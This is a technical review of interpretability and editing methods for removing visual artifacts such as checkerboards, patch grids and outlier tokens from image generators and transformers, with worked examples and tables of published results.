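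The real measurement is coarser than this example. The researchers search up to a distance of 30 in 20 steps, which are too few to locate a zero at distance 1. If the activation never reaches zero, they use its value at the end of the range. The numbers in a latent code rarely go beyond ±3, so much of the search covers codes the generator would almost never receive. In their trials, though, the search distance made little difference to the results.

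An image's score is the total size of the negative curvatures of all active neurons in one layer. Some generators also allow negative activations, which count when their curvature is positive. A high score means that many neurons have narrow peaks around the code that produced the image.

Jeong and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why such neurons might produce defects. If a neuron's contribution makes the discriminator more likely to reject an image, a training step reduces the neuron's activation for that image. Over many images, this shrinks the region of latent codes where the neuron is active. If training ends before the region disappears, the neuron can still spoil images generated from the small region that remains. They derive this for a simplified version of the original GAN and leave the full explanation open.

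### Measuring the realism of one image

FID can't rate single images, so the researchers used the *realism score*, which Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, introduced for this purpose. Like FID, it compares pictures by the internal features of a trained image classifier. Each real photograph r gets a sphere that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real photographs, r_k. For a generated image g, the score is

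R(g) = maxᵣ ‖r − r_k‖ / ‖g − r‖.

If a photograph's sphere has radius 6 and the generated image is 5 away from the photograph, the ratio of radius to distance is 1.2. At a distance of 8, it would be 0.75. The score is the largest such ratio over all the photographs, so it is at least 1 when the image lies inside some sphere. Unusual photographs have few close neighbours and therefore very large spheres, which can give a bad image a high score. To prevent this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discard the larger half of the spheres.

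The score tends to be higher for typical pictures. Among the faces Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated, those with high scores had less varied backgrounds and accessories, while low-scoring ones often included hats or microphones. An edit that removes a hat could therefore raise the score without repairing anything. The score may also respond weakly to a checkerboard, because it uses features from a late layer of the classifier. The researchers chose that layer because they think features that depend less on exact spatial arrangement work better.

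### Detection and correction in seven generators

For the detection test, Jeong and colleagues drew 10,000 latent codes for each of seven trained generators and measured local activation in layer 4. They compared the 1,000 images with the most local activation to the 1,000 with the least and to 30 random groups. For the correction test, they applied sequential correction to the group with the most local activation, using each unit's average curvature instead of the classifier's score. They stopped at layer 4 and used 100 units and a factor of 0.9. The table gives average realism scores.

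| Generator | Random groups | Least local activation | Most local activation | Most, after correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 1.028 ± 0.003 | 1.042 | 1.017 | 1.002 | −0.015 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 1.036 ± 0.004 | 1.059 | 1.012 | 1.000 | −0.012 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 1.076 ± 0.004 | 1.132 | 1.011 | 1.018 | +0.007 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 1.066 ± 0.004 | 1.084 | 1.044 | 1.061 | +0.017 |
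| StyleGAN2, cats | 1.048 ± 0.004 | 1.071 | 1.027 | 1.047 | +0.020 |
| StyleGAN2, horses | 1.056 ± 0.004 | 1.046 | 1.053 | 1.054 | +0.001 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1.075 ± 0.004 | 1.077 | 1.069 | 1.097 | +0.028 |

In six generators, the images with the least local activation were more realistic, as expected. The exception was horses, where the group expected to be better scored 1.046, lower than both the group expected to be worse and the random groups. For StyleGAN2 faces, the difference was small, and the better group's score was within the spread of the random groups.

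The researchers also measured *perceptual path length*, how much the picture changes when the latent code changes slightly. It was higher for the group with more local activation in all seven generators, including the one for horses. But both measures describe how smoothly the generator responds to its latent code, so their agreement is weaker evidence of visible defects than the realism score is.

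Correction raised the realism score in five generators and lowered it in two. The gains for StyleGAN2's cars, cats and faces were four to seven times the spread of the random groups. The gain for Progressive GAN faces was less than twice the spread, and the gain for horses was negligible. The losses for bedrooms and churches were five and three times the spread. This comparison is rough because the random groups contain different images, while the correction test scores the same images before and after the edit, which should reduce the role of chance.

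Jeong and colleagues suggest that the bedrooms and churches had severe artifacts and may need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation. That would explain why the scores didn't improve, but not why they fell. The edit probably also removed something those images needed. Sequential correction using the classifier's scores had improved both kinds of scene, churches most of all, but that test continued the correction to layer 6 and measured the results with FID. The new test has no control with randomly chosen units, so even the gains may not depend on choosing units by curvature.

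The result for StyleGAN2 faces is also suspicious because, after correction, the supposedly worst images scored 1.097, above the 1.077 of the supposedly best ones. The edit may have made the faces more typical as well as less defective.

### Switching off rarely active neurons

A simpler criterion is how often a neuron is active at all. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* measures this over 30,000 generated images and classes a neuron as rare if its activation is positive in at most 30% of them. It then sets the rare neurons to zero in several early layers, one layer after another.

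Unlike the curvature, this criterion gives the same list of neurons for every image, so the edit can be permanent. The generator would need a fixed mask rather than a change to its convolution weights, because a convolution uses the same weights at every position and the list can include the neuron at a unit's top left corner but not the one at its centre.

The edit was tested on 1,300 defective faces from StyleGAN2. These faces had an FID of 48.9 before the edit. Layers 0, 1 and 3 have grids of 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16, respectively.

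| Neurons set to zero | Layer 0 | Layers 0, 1 | Layers 0, 1, 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in at most 30% of images | 44.9 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Active in at most 50% | 36.3 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| Active in more than 70% | 74.1 | 147.2 | 155.1 | 163.0 |
| Random 30% of active neurons | 43.5 | 52.4 | 178.0 | 226.7 |

At the best setting, switching off rarely active neurons lowered FID by 39%. Switching off frequently active neurons ruined the images so badly that faces lost their basic shape. The random control is harder to interpret. In layer 0 alone, switching off random neurons worked slightly better than switching off rare ones, so a small drop in FID isn't evidence that the method chose the right neurons. Random ablation over three layers severely damaged the results, but it also switched off frequently active neurons, and it may have switched off many more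 neurons than the rare-neuron edit did.

Rare neurons also contribute to variety. Out of 50,000 images, the researchers compared the 2,000 with the most active rare neurons to the 2,000 with the fewest. They measured *precision*, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real photographs, and *recall*, the share of real photographs that fall within the range of generated images. For Progressive GAN faces, the images with the fewest active rare neurons had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.11, while those with the most had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.32. The same trade-off appeared in all six generators they tested. They did not measure recall before and after the edit, so it's unclear how much the repair reduces variety.

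One of their examples is a StyleGAN2 face with a strange object on the chin and a grid-like background. Switching off rare neurons up to layer 3 repaired the chin. Switching them off in later layers too removed most of the background and changed the hairstyle. They do not discuss the grid separately or give its period, so the example can't show that the method removes a grid while keeping the rest of the picture.

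### Marking the defect on the picture

Zhou and Yamaguchi's *An Interactive Tuning Method for Generator Networks Trained by GAN* also uses no labelled dataset, but a person has to mark the defect on one generated image. The program shrinks the marked region to the size of each unit's grid and ranks the units by their highest or average activation inside it. The user switches off units from the top of the list and sees the new picture immediately. This usually takes less than five minutes.

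To protect other objects, the user can also mark regions to keep, and the program then ranks units by

r = r₁ − max(r₂, 0),

where r₁ is the unit's relevance to the unwanted region and r₂ its relevance to the region to keep. A unit with r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 4 drops to 1, below a unit with r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 0.

For colour changes, the program instead uses *Deep Taylor Decomposition* to trace selected colour channels backwards through the network. The researchers changed colours by switching off units in late layers, while the units they switched off for objects and textures were mostly in the middle layers.

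In a StyleGAN2 generator of cats, switching off two units removed a watermark and switching off a third removed a caption. Removing a pattern from bedcovers took 20 units in four layers. The edits also removed similar stains, patterns or watermarks from other images made by the same generator. Zhou and Yamaguchi show this only with example pictures and report no scores or counts.

The edits also had side effects. Removing the bedcover pattern changed the colour and wrinkles of the fabric. Several edits involved unit 349 in layer 2 of the Progressive GAN bedroom generator. Switching off that unit alone removed a stain from a wall, but in another image, switching it off with one other unit also removed a bedside table and a bed throw. The top-ranked unit is not always the right one, so the user has to choose among the candidates by trying them.

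### Related signals in diffusion models

Label-free methods also exist for diffusion models, but the recent ones modify the sampling procedure instead of choosing units. A unit in a diffusion model has a different activation at every sampling step.

*Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* locates defective regions by their abrupt updates, then adds noise there about halfway through sampling so that the remaining steps can redraw them. FID improved on all five datasets, but usually only slightly. It fell from 36.69 to 36.28 on faces and from 29.36 to 27.66 on horses. On sets of 100 defective and 100 normal images, the method correctly classified 56.7% of faces and 70.3% of horses, where guessing would give 50%. It tends to miss defects in low-contrast images.

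In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) use a measure closer to local activation. They change the starting noise slightly and measure how much the finished image varies. On 128 generated hands, this separated malformed hands from correct ones slightly better than an earlier method based on the model's intermediate predictions. An estimate of *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways the model could vary an image, worked better still. Malformed hands had higher values, as if the number of fingers were free to vary.

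Sobieski and colleagues then steer the last part of sampling towards images with a lower dimension, and report fewer malformed structures than with other correction methods. The signal needs no labels, but they used human judgements of the hands to choose the noise level at which it worked best. The correction also favours the most probable images, so it may reduce variety.

High curvature need not indicate a defect. In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) measure how quickly the direction of greatest change in the image turns as the latent code moves. In latent diffusion models, this curvature correlated with fine detail in normal images, but was higher and much less related to detail in defective ones. They measure curvature for the whole generator, not for single neurons, but their results suggest that a method that only penalises curvature could also remove texture. They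 do not propose a way to repair the defects.

### Patterns that appear in every image

None of these studies tests a checkerboard that appears in every image, but the signals' definitions suggest that most of them would miss it. A neuron that contributes to the pattern for almost every latent code has no narrow peak, so its curvature is close to zero. It is also active in nearly all images, and the rare-neuron method deliberately leaves such neurons alone. The diffusion method that looks for abrupt updates bases its threshold on the image's own updates, so a pattern that covers the whole image may not stand out.

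A person can mark the checkerboard pattern in an image, but many units that don't cause it would also be active in the marked area. Marking a region to keep wouldn't help if the pattern covers that region too.

Layer 4 is also too coarse for a fine pattern, but Jeong and colleagues chose it partly to limit computing time. Measuring one latent code there took 5.6 seconds for Progressive GAN and 26.4 seconds for StyleGAN2, so 10,000 codes would take about 16 and 73 hours on a single GPU. A single channel at 256×256 has 65,536 neurons, twice as many as all 512 units of layer 4 combined.

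A checkerboard that appears in only some images would be a better target, since the neurons behind it might be active only for some latent codes. For a checkerboard that appears in every image, the phase sums are more useful, and they also need no labelled images.

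## Activation patching and circuit tracing in image generators

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another. It can isolate the difference between an image with a checkerboard and one without. Researchers have developed the technique mostly on language models. A brief literature search found no study that uses it to trace a checkerboard in an image generator, but the search could have missed one. Such an experiment isn't hard to design, and most of its difficulties come from how upsampling works.

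### Designing the experiment

The experiment needs a measure of pattern strength. For a layer that doubles resolution, one could subtract the average brightness of the odd columns from that of the even columns in a smooth area of the picture. Real textures can alternate too, so the measure needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues look for a lattice by comparing each peak in the picture's frequency spectrum with the frequencies around it.

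The researcher generates an image with the pattern and measures its strength, S_pattern. Another run, the *donor*, produces an image with little or no pattern. The researcher measures its strength, S_donor, and saves its activations. The next step is to repeat the original run, overwrite one component's activation with the donor's, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure S_patched. The share of the pattern removed is

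(S_pattern − S_patched) / (S_pattern − S_donor).

Suppose the checkerboard pattern's strength is 8 in the original run, 2 in the donor run and 3.5 after patching. The patch removed 4.5 of the 6-point difference between the runs, or 75%. The researcher then restores the component and tests the next one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalises scores in the same way, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the full effect.

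Scores can also fall outside this range. Suppose one channel contributes 9 to the pattern's strength and another contributes −1, for a total of 8, while in the donor run each contributes 1, for a total of 2. Patching only the first channel lowers the strength to 0, which removes 133% of the difference between the runs. Patching only the second raises it to 10, for a score of −33%. A negative score means the channel was partly cancelling the pattern.

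Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching large components first, then smaller ones. In a generator that is a plain chain of layers, however, patching a whole layer makes every later layer compute exactly what it computed in the donor run. The score is therefore 100% at every layer, so the experiment has to begin with groups of channels. Whole-layer patching is informative only where part of the signal bypasses the layer, as in networks with skip connections.

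Once a group of channels seems responsible for the pattern, a stricter test is to keep only those channels at their original values and replace all the others in the layer with donor values. If the pattern remains at nearly full strength, the group is enough to produce it. As with ablation, the original patch must also leave the rest of the picture intact.

### Finding a donor when every image has the pattern

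Patching locates the components that handle whatever differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". A donor run about the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while a donor run in Italian locates those that handle the language. To locate the components behind a checkerboard, the donor run should therefore show the same scene without the pattern. If only some images have the pattern, small changes to the starting noise might produce such a pair. If every image has it, the researcher has to construct a donor.

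One standard substitute is *mean ablation*, which replaces an activation with its average over many inputs. This could blur away image content, such as coats and walls, but keep the checkerboard the researcher wants to remove. The checkerboard follows the pixel grid, so its light and dark positions often coincide from one image to the next and remain after averaging.

Averaging over shifted positions works better. This uses the box filter that Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya added to trained networks, but applies it to one channel at a time. Activations that alternate between 5 and 3, for example, all become 4.

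The filter also blurs other detail, which might itself weaken the final pattern. A control would average each activation with the one two positions away, which also blurs other detail but leaves an alternation such as 5, 3, 5, 3 unchanged. If the final pattern weakens with the original filter but not with the control, the channel's alternation probably caused it.

The shift also has to happen at the right resolution. In a latent diffusion model with eightfold enlargement, moving the latent by one position moves the picture by eight pixels. Eight pixels is a whole number of two-pixel periods, so the checkerboard patterns in the two pictures line up and averaging doesn't cancel them.

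Another possible donor is a copy of the same network, edited so that the upsampling layer's kernels have equal phase sums. Given the same input, it should produce nearly the same image without that layer's checkerboard. Patching its later activations into the original network would show which channels carry the pattern to the output. Using this donor assumes that the upsampling layer is the source of the pattern. A separately trained network with resize-convolution wouldn't work as a donor, because channels with the same index in the two networks have no particular relation.

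### When the upsampling layer makes the pattern

The main difficulty is that the activations before the faulty layer may contain no trace of the checkerboard. An ordinary convolution computes every output position in the same way, but an upsampling layer computes them differently depending on their phase. Sugawara and colleagues cite signal-processing work that identifies this *periodic time-variance* as the cause of checkerboards in linear interpolators.

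In the earlier two-channel example, channel A's activation is 1 everywhere, but its kernel makes the output alternate by 1. If A's activation is 0.25 in the donor run, patching in that value reduces the alternation to 0.25. The experiment correctly shows that the pattern depends on A, but the fault is in the weights that the next layer applies to A's activation, not in the activation itself.

The result is more misleading for units further upstream. Suppose an early unit helps draw red coats and raises A's activation. Replacing the early unit's activation with its value from a grey-coat run lowers A, and the checkerboard fades with the colour. The early unit could score 75% even though it only supplies input to a faulty layer, and an editor who trusted that score would damp units that draw red. The risk is realistic because *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* found the strongest patterns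 in vivid colours.

It helps to measure the alternation in each layer's input and output before patching anything. If a layer's input is flat and its output alternates, that layer creates the pattern, and its phase sums show how much each channel contributes. Patching is more useful further downstream, where nonlinear functions and convolutions may amplify or remove the pattern. It could also help with a pattern that a generator learned from its discriminator, since that pattern may not come from a single faulty upsampling layer.

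*Path patching* isolates one route by which a component affects the output. It sends the donor's activation to only one later component, while all the others receive the original value. For example, a channel might feed the upsampling layer directly and also affect a normalisation step that rescales other channels. Path patching can measure these two effects separately, whereas ordinary patching combines them.

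### Ablating layers in a diffusion model

The closest published work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025), studies how generators work in general. Roy trained a 262-million-parameter model on 2,000 synthetic faces and 2,000 photographs of celebrities, all at 64×64 pixels. The model is a U-Net, in which an encoder shrinks the input, a decoder enlarges it again, and skip connections link the two. It has attention layers only at the 16×16 and 8×8 resolutions.

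Roy removed the output of one group of layers at a time and measured how much the squared error rose. On synthetic faces at one stage of denoising, the error was 0.0246 without any edit. It rose by 23.5% when Roy removed the early encoder layers, 121.9% for the late decoder layers, and 153.8% for the middle layers. Roy suggests that errors in the late decoder do so much damage because few layers remain to correct them. Few layers would also remain to correct a checkerboard that begins there.

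These experiments ablate large groups of layers without using a donor run, so they show how much the model relies on each group but not what the group contributes to a particular pattern. Roy describes the last phase of denoising as enhancing quality and removing artifacts, but doesn't measure an artifact or test which component removes it.

The more specific claims about circuits are weaker. Roy labels attention heads as performing edge detection or texture analysis, partly according to how widely their attention spreads, but acknowledges that testing the link between specialisation and importance would require ablating heads individually. The reported ablation effects range from 25.6% to 128.3% in the abstract but from 23.5% to 153.8% in the results. The main comparison tested whether real faces need more complex circuits than synthetic ones, but didn't establish a difference. Over five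 training runs, the complexity ratio was 1.01 ± 0.11, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.10.

### Editing features from a sparse autoencoder

A channel may help draw several things, each of which may also involve many other channels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network meant to separate these overlapping roles. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained such networks on Stable Diffusion and used them to stop it from drawing chosen styles and objects. This method edits the generator's activations and leaves its weights unchanged.

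They took activations from two attention blocks of the U-Net, each with 16×16 positions and 1,280 numbers per position. For one position's activations x, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, b is a learned constant, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The list z gives the strength of each feature, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. The autoencoder treats every position as a separate example, without information about where it lies in the image.

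Cywiński and Deja find the features for a style such as Cartoon by comparing images in that style with other images. A feature's score is its share of the total feature activation in cartoons minus its share in other images. A feature that accounts for 5% of the activation in cartoons and 1% in other images would score 0.04. During generation, the method multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number wherever they are more active than average, converts the result back into ordinary activations, and passes these to the next block.

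The researchers tested this on 50 styles and 20 objects, using image classifiers to judge the results:

| Measure | Removing a style | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Target no longer recognised | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Other styles or objects of the same kind still recognised | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Object recognised after removing a style, or style after removing an object | 98.1% | 76.8% |

The edits were better at removing styles than objects. FID was 61.43, compared with 54.21 to 182.01 for nine other methods. The comparison has no FID for the unedited generator, so it doesn't show how much the edits reduced image quality. Generation took about 10% longer.

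The features that Cywiński and Deja discuss represent styles and objects, not visual defects. The closest to a defect are the features for the Bricks style, which respond to its characteristic texture. This suggests that a sparse autoencoder can pick out a repeating pattern, at least when the user has asked for it.

These blocks are also unlikely to contain a useful feature for a fine checkerboard. If the pattern originates in the separate decoder, it can't appear in the U-Net's activations, and finding a feature for it would require training an autoencoder on the decoder instead. Even then, the score requires some images without the defect, so the donor problem remains.

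### Whether memorised images sit in a few neurons

Editing a few components only works if the behaviour depends on those components. Research on *memorisation*, in which a diffusion model reproduces an image from its training data, has tested this assumption thoroughly. Although memorised images aren't visual defects, the experiments show how an edit can appear to succeed while the model can still reproduce the image in other ways.

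*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) studied 500 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images, either exactly or in their general composition. It searched the attention layers through which the prompt influences the picture, treating each output of such a layer as a neuron. The method, NeMo, first selects neurons whose activation on a memorised prompt is more than five standard deviations from its normal average. It lowers this threshold until switching off the selected neurons makes the first denoising steps vary normally between seeds. It then switches layers and individual neurons back on, leaving off only those whose deactivation is needed for this variation.

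For exactly memorised images, the median number of selected neurons was 4. Skipping the last selection stage raised the median to 26.5, so most of the initial candidates were unnecessary. In 28 cases, a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. FID on ordinary prompts changed little even with 750 neurons switched off.

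Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are often responsible for memorising particular images. They also say that these neurons trigger the reproduction of an image, while other parts of the network carry it out. If so, another trigger might still make the network reproduce the image after these neurons are edited.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Finding DoRI*. All five researchers behind NeMo took part, so the paper revises their own conclusion. The image model receives the prompt as a *text embedding*, which consists of lists of numbers. The team adjusted this embedding in 50 small steps to make the edited model reproduce a given training image. They counted an image as still memorised if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it. They also tested Wanda, a method that removes individual weights from other layers.

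| Model and images | Reproduced from the original prompt | Reproduced from an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, memorised images | 98% | |
| Edited with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Edited with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Unedited, non-memorised images | 0% | 0% |

The last row is an important control because an embedding can describe almost any image if it is adjusted enough, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps, so the method evidently recovered something the model still contained when it succeeded in 50.

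There is further evidence against locality. For one memorised image, 100 random starting embeddings all led to successful triggers, which stayed widely scattered. The activations these triggers produced differed about as much as those for different images. The pruning methods also selected different weights for different triggers. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% eliminated the memorised images but substantially damaged the model.

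Fine-tuning the whole model against newly found triggers worked. It left only 2% of the memorised images recoverable and improved FID from 14.44 to 13.61. However, this is retraining, and it requires ordinary training images as well as replacements for the memorised ones.

The two sets of results are compatible if NeMo finds the route that a particular prompt uses. Blocking that route may be enough for a visual defect, since people don't design embeddings to restore one. But some ordinary prompts that the editor never tried could produce the same defect by another route, and testing the edit only on the images used to find the neurons would miss this. For a checkerboard caused by unequal phase sums, however, the calculation shows that the defect comes from the kernels of one layer, whatever the prompt. The memorisation results therefore give no reason to expect it to return by another route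 once those kernels have been corrected.

Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron's edits withstood the UnlearnDiffAtk attack much better than rival methods did. But Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the same attack failed to recover memorised images after pruning, while their own method succeeded. Withstanding UnlearnDiffAtk is therefore limited evidence that a model can no longer produce the target.

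### Which patching results to trust

A patching score depends on how the researcher measures the effect. In the worked example, strengths of 8, 2 and 3.5 gave a score of 75%. For the same pictures, a measure of spectral power would square the strengths to 64, 4 and 12.25, giving a score of 86%, and a logarithmic scale would give 60%. Squaring also hides the direction of the pattern. If patching reversed the light and dark pixels and left a signed strength of −3.5, the squared measure would still give 86%, although the patch had overshot.

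Zhang and Nanda found comparable problems in language models when they tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They created the corrupted run either by adding random noise to the representation of the landmark or by substituting a different landmark. With noise, a group of layers around layer 16 stood out clearly, with a peak two to five times as high as with substitution. But in some arithmetic tasks in another model, substitution gave the sharper peak.

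They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never encounters in normal use. In another task, a component that earlier research had found helpful appeared harmful when they used noise. They therefore recommend realistic substitutions and a signed measure that can detect components working against the result. So in an image generator, a real image without the checkerboard pattern would be a better donor than one made by shifting and averaging, because later layers may never have received such smooth activations.

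Patching part of a component raises another problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing activations along a chosen direction can affect the output through a normally inactive pathway. Suppose a late layer has three channels with activations (8, 8, 0) in the patterned run and (2, 2, 0) in the donor run. The pattern's strength is the first activation plus twice the third, which is always zero in normal use. The second activation has no effect.

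Patching only along the direction (0, 1, 1), which combines the second and third channels equally, changes the activations to (8, 5, −3) and the strength to 8 + 2 × (−3) = 2. The patch appears to remove the whole pattern, but the first channel, which causes it, hasn't changed. Instead, the third channel has become active and cancels the pattern. Patching the second and third channels completely gives (8, 2, 0) and leaves the strength at 8, which shows that they weren't causing the pattern.

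*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their case. How much the problem matters also depends on the purpose of the patch. The patch worked as an edit on this image, but as an explanation it points to the wrong channels, and the cancellation might fail on other images. Edits to sparse-autoencoder features also act along directions, so they should get the same check. SAeUron's negative multipliers give features values they never have in normal use, so some of its edits may cancel a concept further down the network instead of removing the concept's source.

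Patching can also miss a component that matters. In some language models, other components take over when one stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these other components replaced about 70% of the lost effect. If the same happened in a generator, removing a channel that contributed 6 to a checkerboard's strength would lower that strength by only 1.8. The channel would still be detectable but would look much less important than it is.

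The circuit a search finds can vary with the input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for the same copying task in five language models. Circuits found with rare words differed from those found with common words, and even repeated searches on similar words gave different results. Yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The researchers infer that the search was choosing among interchangeable sets of connections.

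Similarly, tracing a checkerboard in pictures of red coats might identify different channels from tracing it in clear skies, even if one upsampling layer causes both. Applying each edit to the other set of pictures would test this. The earlier result also weakens one argument against local memorisation, because pruning methods might select different weights for the same image even if the mechanism is the same. It doesn't explain why the images came back after pruning, which remains the strongest evidence that the selected weights were not the only ones that could produce them.

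## Patch grids and outlier tokens in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers can have two different defects involving patches. A patch grid is a visible pattern in the output image that repeats at every patch border. Outlier tokens occur inside the network at a few irregular positions, and the image may still look normal. There is no reason to expect that removing one defect will remove the other.

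### How a patch grid can build up

The most detailed study of a patch grid concerns STRATA, a weather model by Hu and colleagues that is built like a diffusion transformer but doesn't generate images. It predicts the state of the atmosphere ten minutes ahead, takes that prediction as its next input, and repeats this 144 times to forecast a day. Its patches are 4×4 grid cells, and a pattern that repeats every four cells builds up during the forecast. The pattern is easiest to see in smooth quantities, such as the temperature near the ground.

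To explain the pattern, the researchers analyse a simplified network without attention. One matrix, W_E, turns each patch into a token, and another, W_D, turns the token back into a patch. The next state of a patch x is then

x_next = W_A x, with W_A = αI + βW_D W_E.

α is 0 if the network predicts the new state directly and 1 if it predicts the change from the old state. Each step only multiplies some patterns within a patch, the *eigenvectors* of W_A, by a number, the *eigenvalue*. After many steps, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue dominates. Because the same matrix acts on every patch, the same pattern grows in all of them, which produces a grid.

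In an invented example with a two-pixel patch, W_A has rows (1.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 1.05). It leaves a uniform patch unchanged but multiplies any difference between the two pixels by 1.1. A nearly uniform patch of (10.1, 9.9) becomes about (11.0, 9.0) after 24 steps. The average is still 10, but the difference has grown from 0.2 to about 2.

In general, if λ stands for the eigenvalues of W_D W_E, the largest multiplier has size

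ρ = max |α + βλ|,

and a pattern grows if ρ is above 1. With a standard random choice of starting weights, Hu and colleagues put ρ at about 2 even when α is 0 and β is 1. Training can correct this, but only slowly for smooth quantities. These vary so little within a patch that the pattern adds almost nothing to the error of a single step.

The analysis leaves out attention, which lets patches influence each other, and describes the network before training. It also shows only that all patches share the growing pattern. If that pattern were uniform within each patch, the output would look like tiles of different brightness.

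The researchers say the analysis applies to diffusion sampling, since a sampler also runs one network repeatedly, but they test only forecasts. The last step of JiT's default sampler mixes 60% of the old state with 40% of the prediction, so α would be 0.6 and β 0.4, and a pattern with λ = 1.5 would grow by a factor of 1.2. But the mixture changes from step to step, and JiT takes 50 steps instead of 144, so a grid has fewer steps in which to build up. JiT can also draw a border in a single step, because its last layer computes each patch separately.

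### Reducing the grid while the model runs

Hu and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the grid without changing the model's weights.

The most thorough option is to shift the patch borders to each of the 16 possible positions and average the model's predictions at every step. Each grid cell then occupies every position within a patch once, so in principle the pattern cancels. The box filter for transposed convolutions works similarly, but this method averages separate runs instead of neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't necessarily blur the output. However, each step requires 16 predictions instead of one, and would require 256 for JiT, whose patches are 16×16 pixels.

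A method that uses less compute is to choose one random shift at each step, so that the borders move. The researchers found that this reduced the grid but did not prevent it.

The researchers also estimated the pattern from the forecast and subtracted it. Within each local block of patches, they averaged the cells at the same position in each patch to get a template of 16 values. Subtracting this template removed only part of the excess, because the strength of the pattern varies within a block while the template is fixed. If the pattern has a strength of 2 in half of the patches and 1 in the other half, the template has a strength of 1.5. Subtracting it leaves 0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second, where light and dark are reversed.

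They give no measurements for these methods, so it's unclear how much the two less demanding ones help. Shifting is also easier in a weather model that already processes the globe as overlapping tiles. An image generator would need extra pixels around the picture to shift into, and it may have learned to depend on each patch being in a particular position.

### A decoder that interpolates between patches

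Hu and colleagues changed the decoder instead. They started from a two-stage design in which the main transformer processes patches and a small decoder then refines individual grid cells. The original decoder's settings for each cell come only from that cell's own patch token, so they jump at every patch border. Their version interpolates between neighbouring tokens and then applies a small convolution, so the settings change gradually.

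To test this, the researchers trained two models from scratch that differed only in the decoder. They measured the power at a wavelength of four cells and divided it by the average power at slightly longer wavelengths, from 4.3 to 5.3 cells. They then divided the result by the same ratio in the physics simulation the model imitates. A value of 1 means that the forecast has no more of the pattern than the simulation does. These are the values for temperature near the ground:

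| Time into the forecast | Original decoder | Interpolating decoder | STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 12 hours | 1.28 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 18 hours | 1.78 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 24 hours | 2.56 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

With the original decoder, the excess over 1 grows by factors of about 3.5, 2.8 and 2 in successive six-hour periods. This is consistent with a pattern that amplifies itself, although the simplified analysis would predict a constant factor. The interpolating decoder eliminates the excess. STRATA also has an interpolating decoder but keeps some of the pattern. STRATA received this decoder after its first phase of training and was then trained further, so its history differs from that of the other two in several ways.

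Single-step error would have been a poor guide to this defect. The interpolating decoder's single-step error was 15% higher than the original's, yet the two models were about equally accurate 12 hours into a forecast, and only the original produced a growing grid. All the values in the table come from one starting date.

In another experiment, the researchers froze the main transformer and trained only variants of the decoder, all starting from the same partly trained model. This is closer to repairing an existing network. The best variant's one-step error was about a third of the worst variant's, but the researchers did not measure the grid. A new decoder alone might therefore remove the grid from a finished model, but this is unproven.

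### Moving outlier activations into an extra token

Researchers first described outlier tokens in *vision transformers*, which recognise images instead of generating them. The tokens tend to appear in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. According to *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), they hold information about the whole image. In a test on aircraft photographs, a simple classifier identified the type of aircraft from an outlier token 73.3% of the time, compared with 15.5% for an ordinary patch token. The paper's remedy is to train the model with *registers*, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and that take over the role of the outlier tokens.

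Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieve much the same effect in an already trained model. They found that the outlier tokens in OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, appear after the *MLP* in a particular layer. An MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and each of its internal channels, or neurons, has a separate activation for every token. Fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations at the outlier tokens.

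To find such neurons automatically, the researchers run M images through the model and list the positions O in each image where the token's norm exceeds a threshold. They then score each neuron n in the layers up to the point where the outliers appear:

score(n) = (1/M) Σ_images (1/|O|) Σ_{p in O} aₙ(p),

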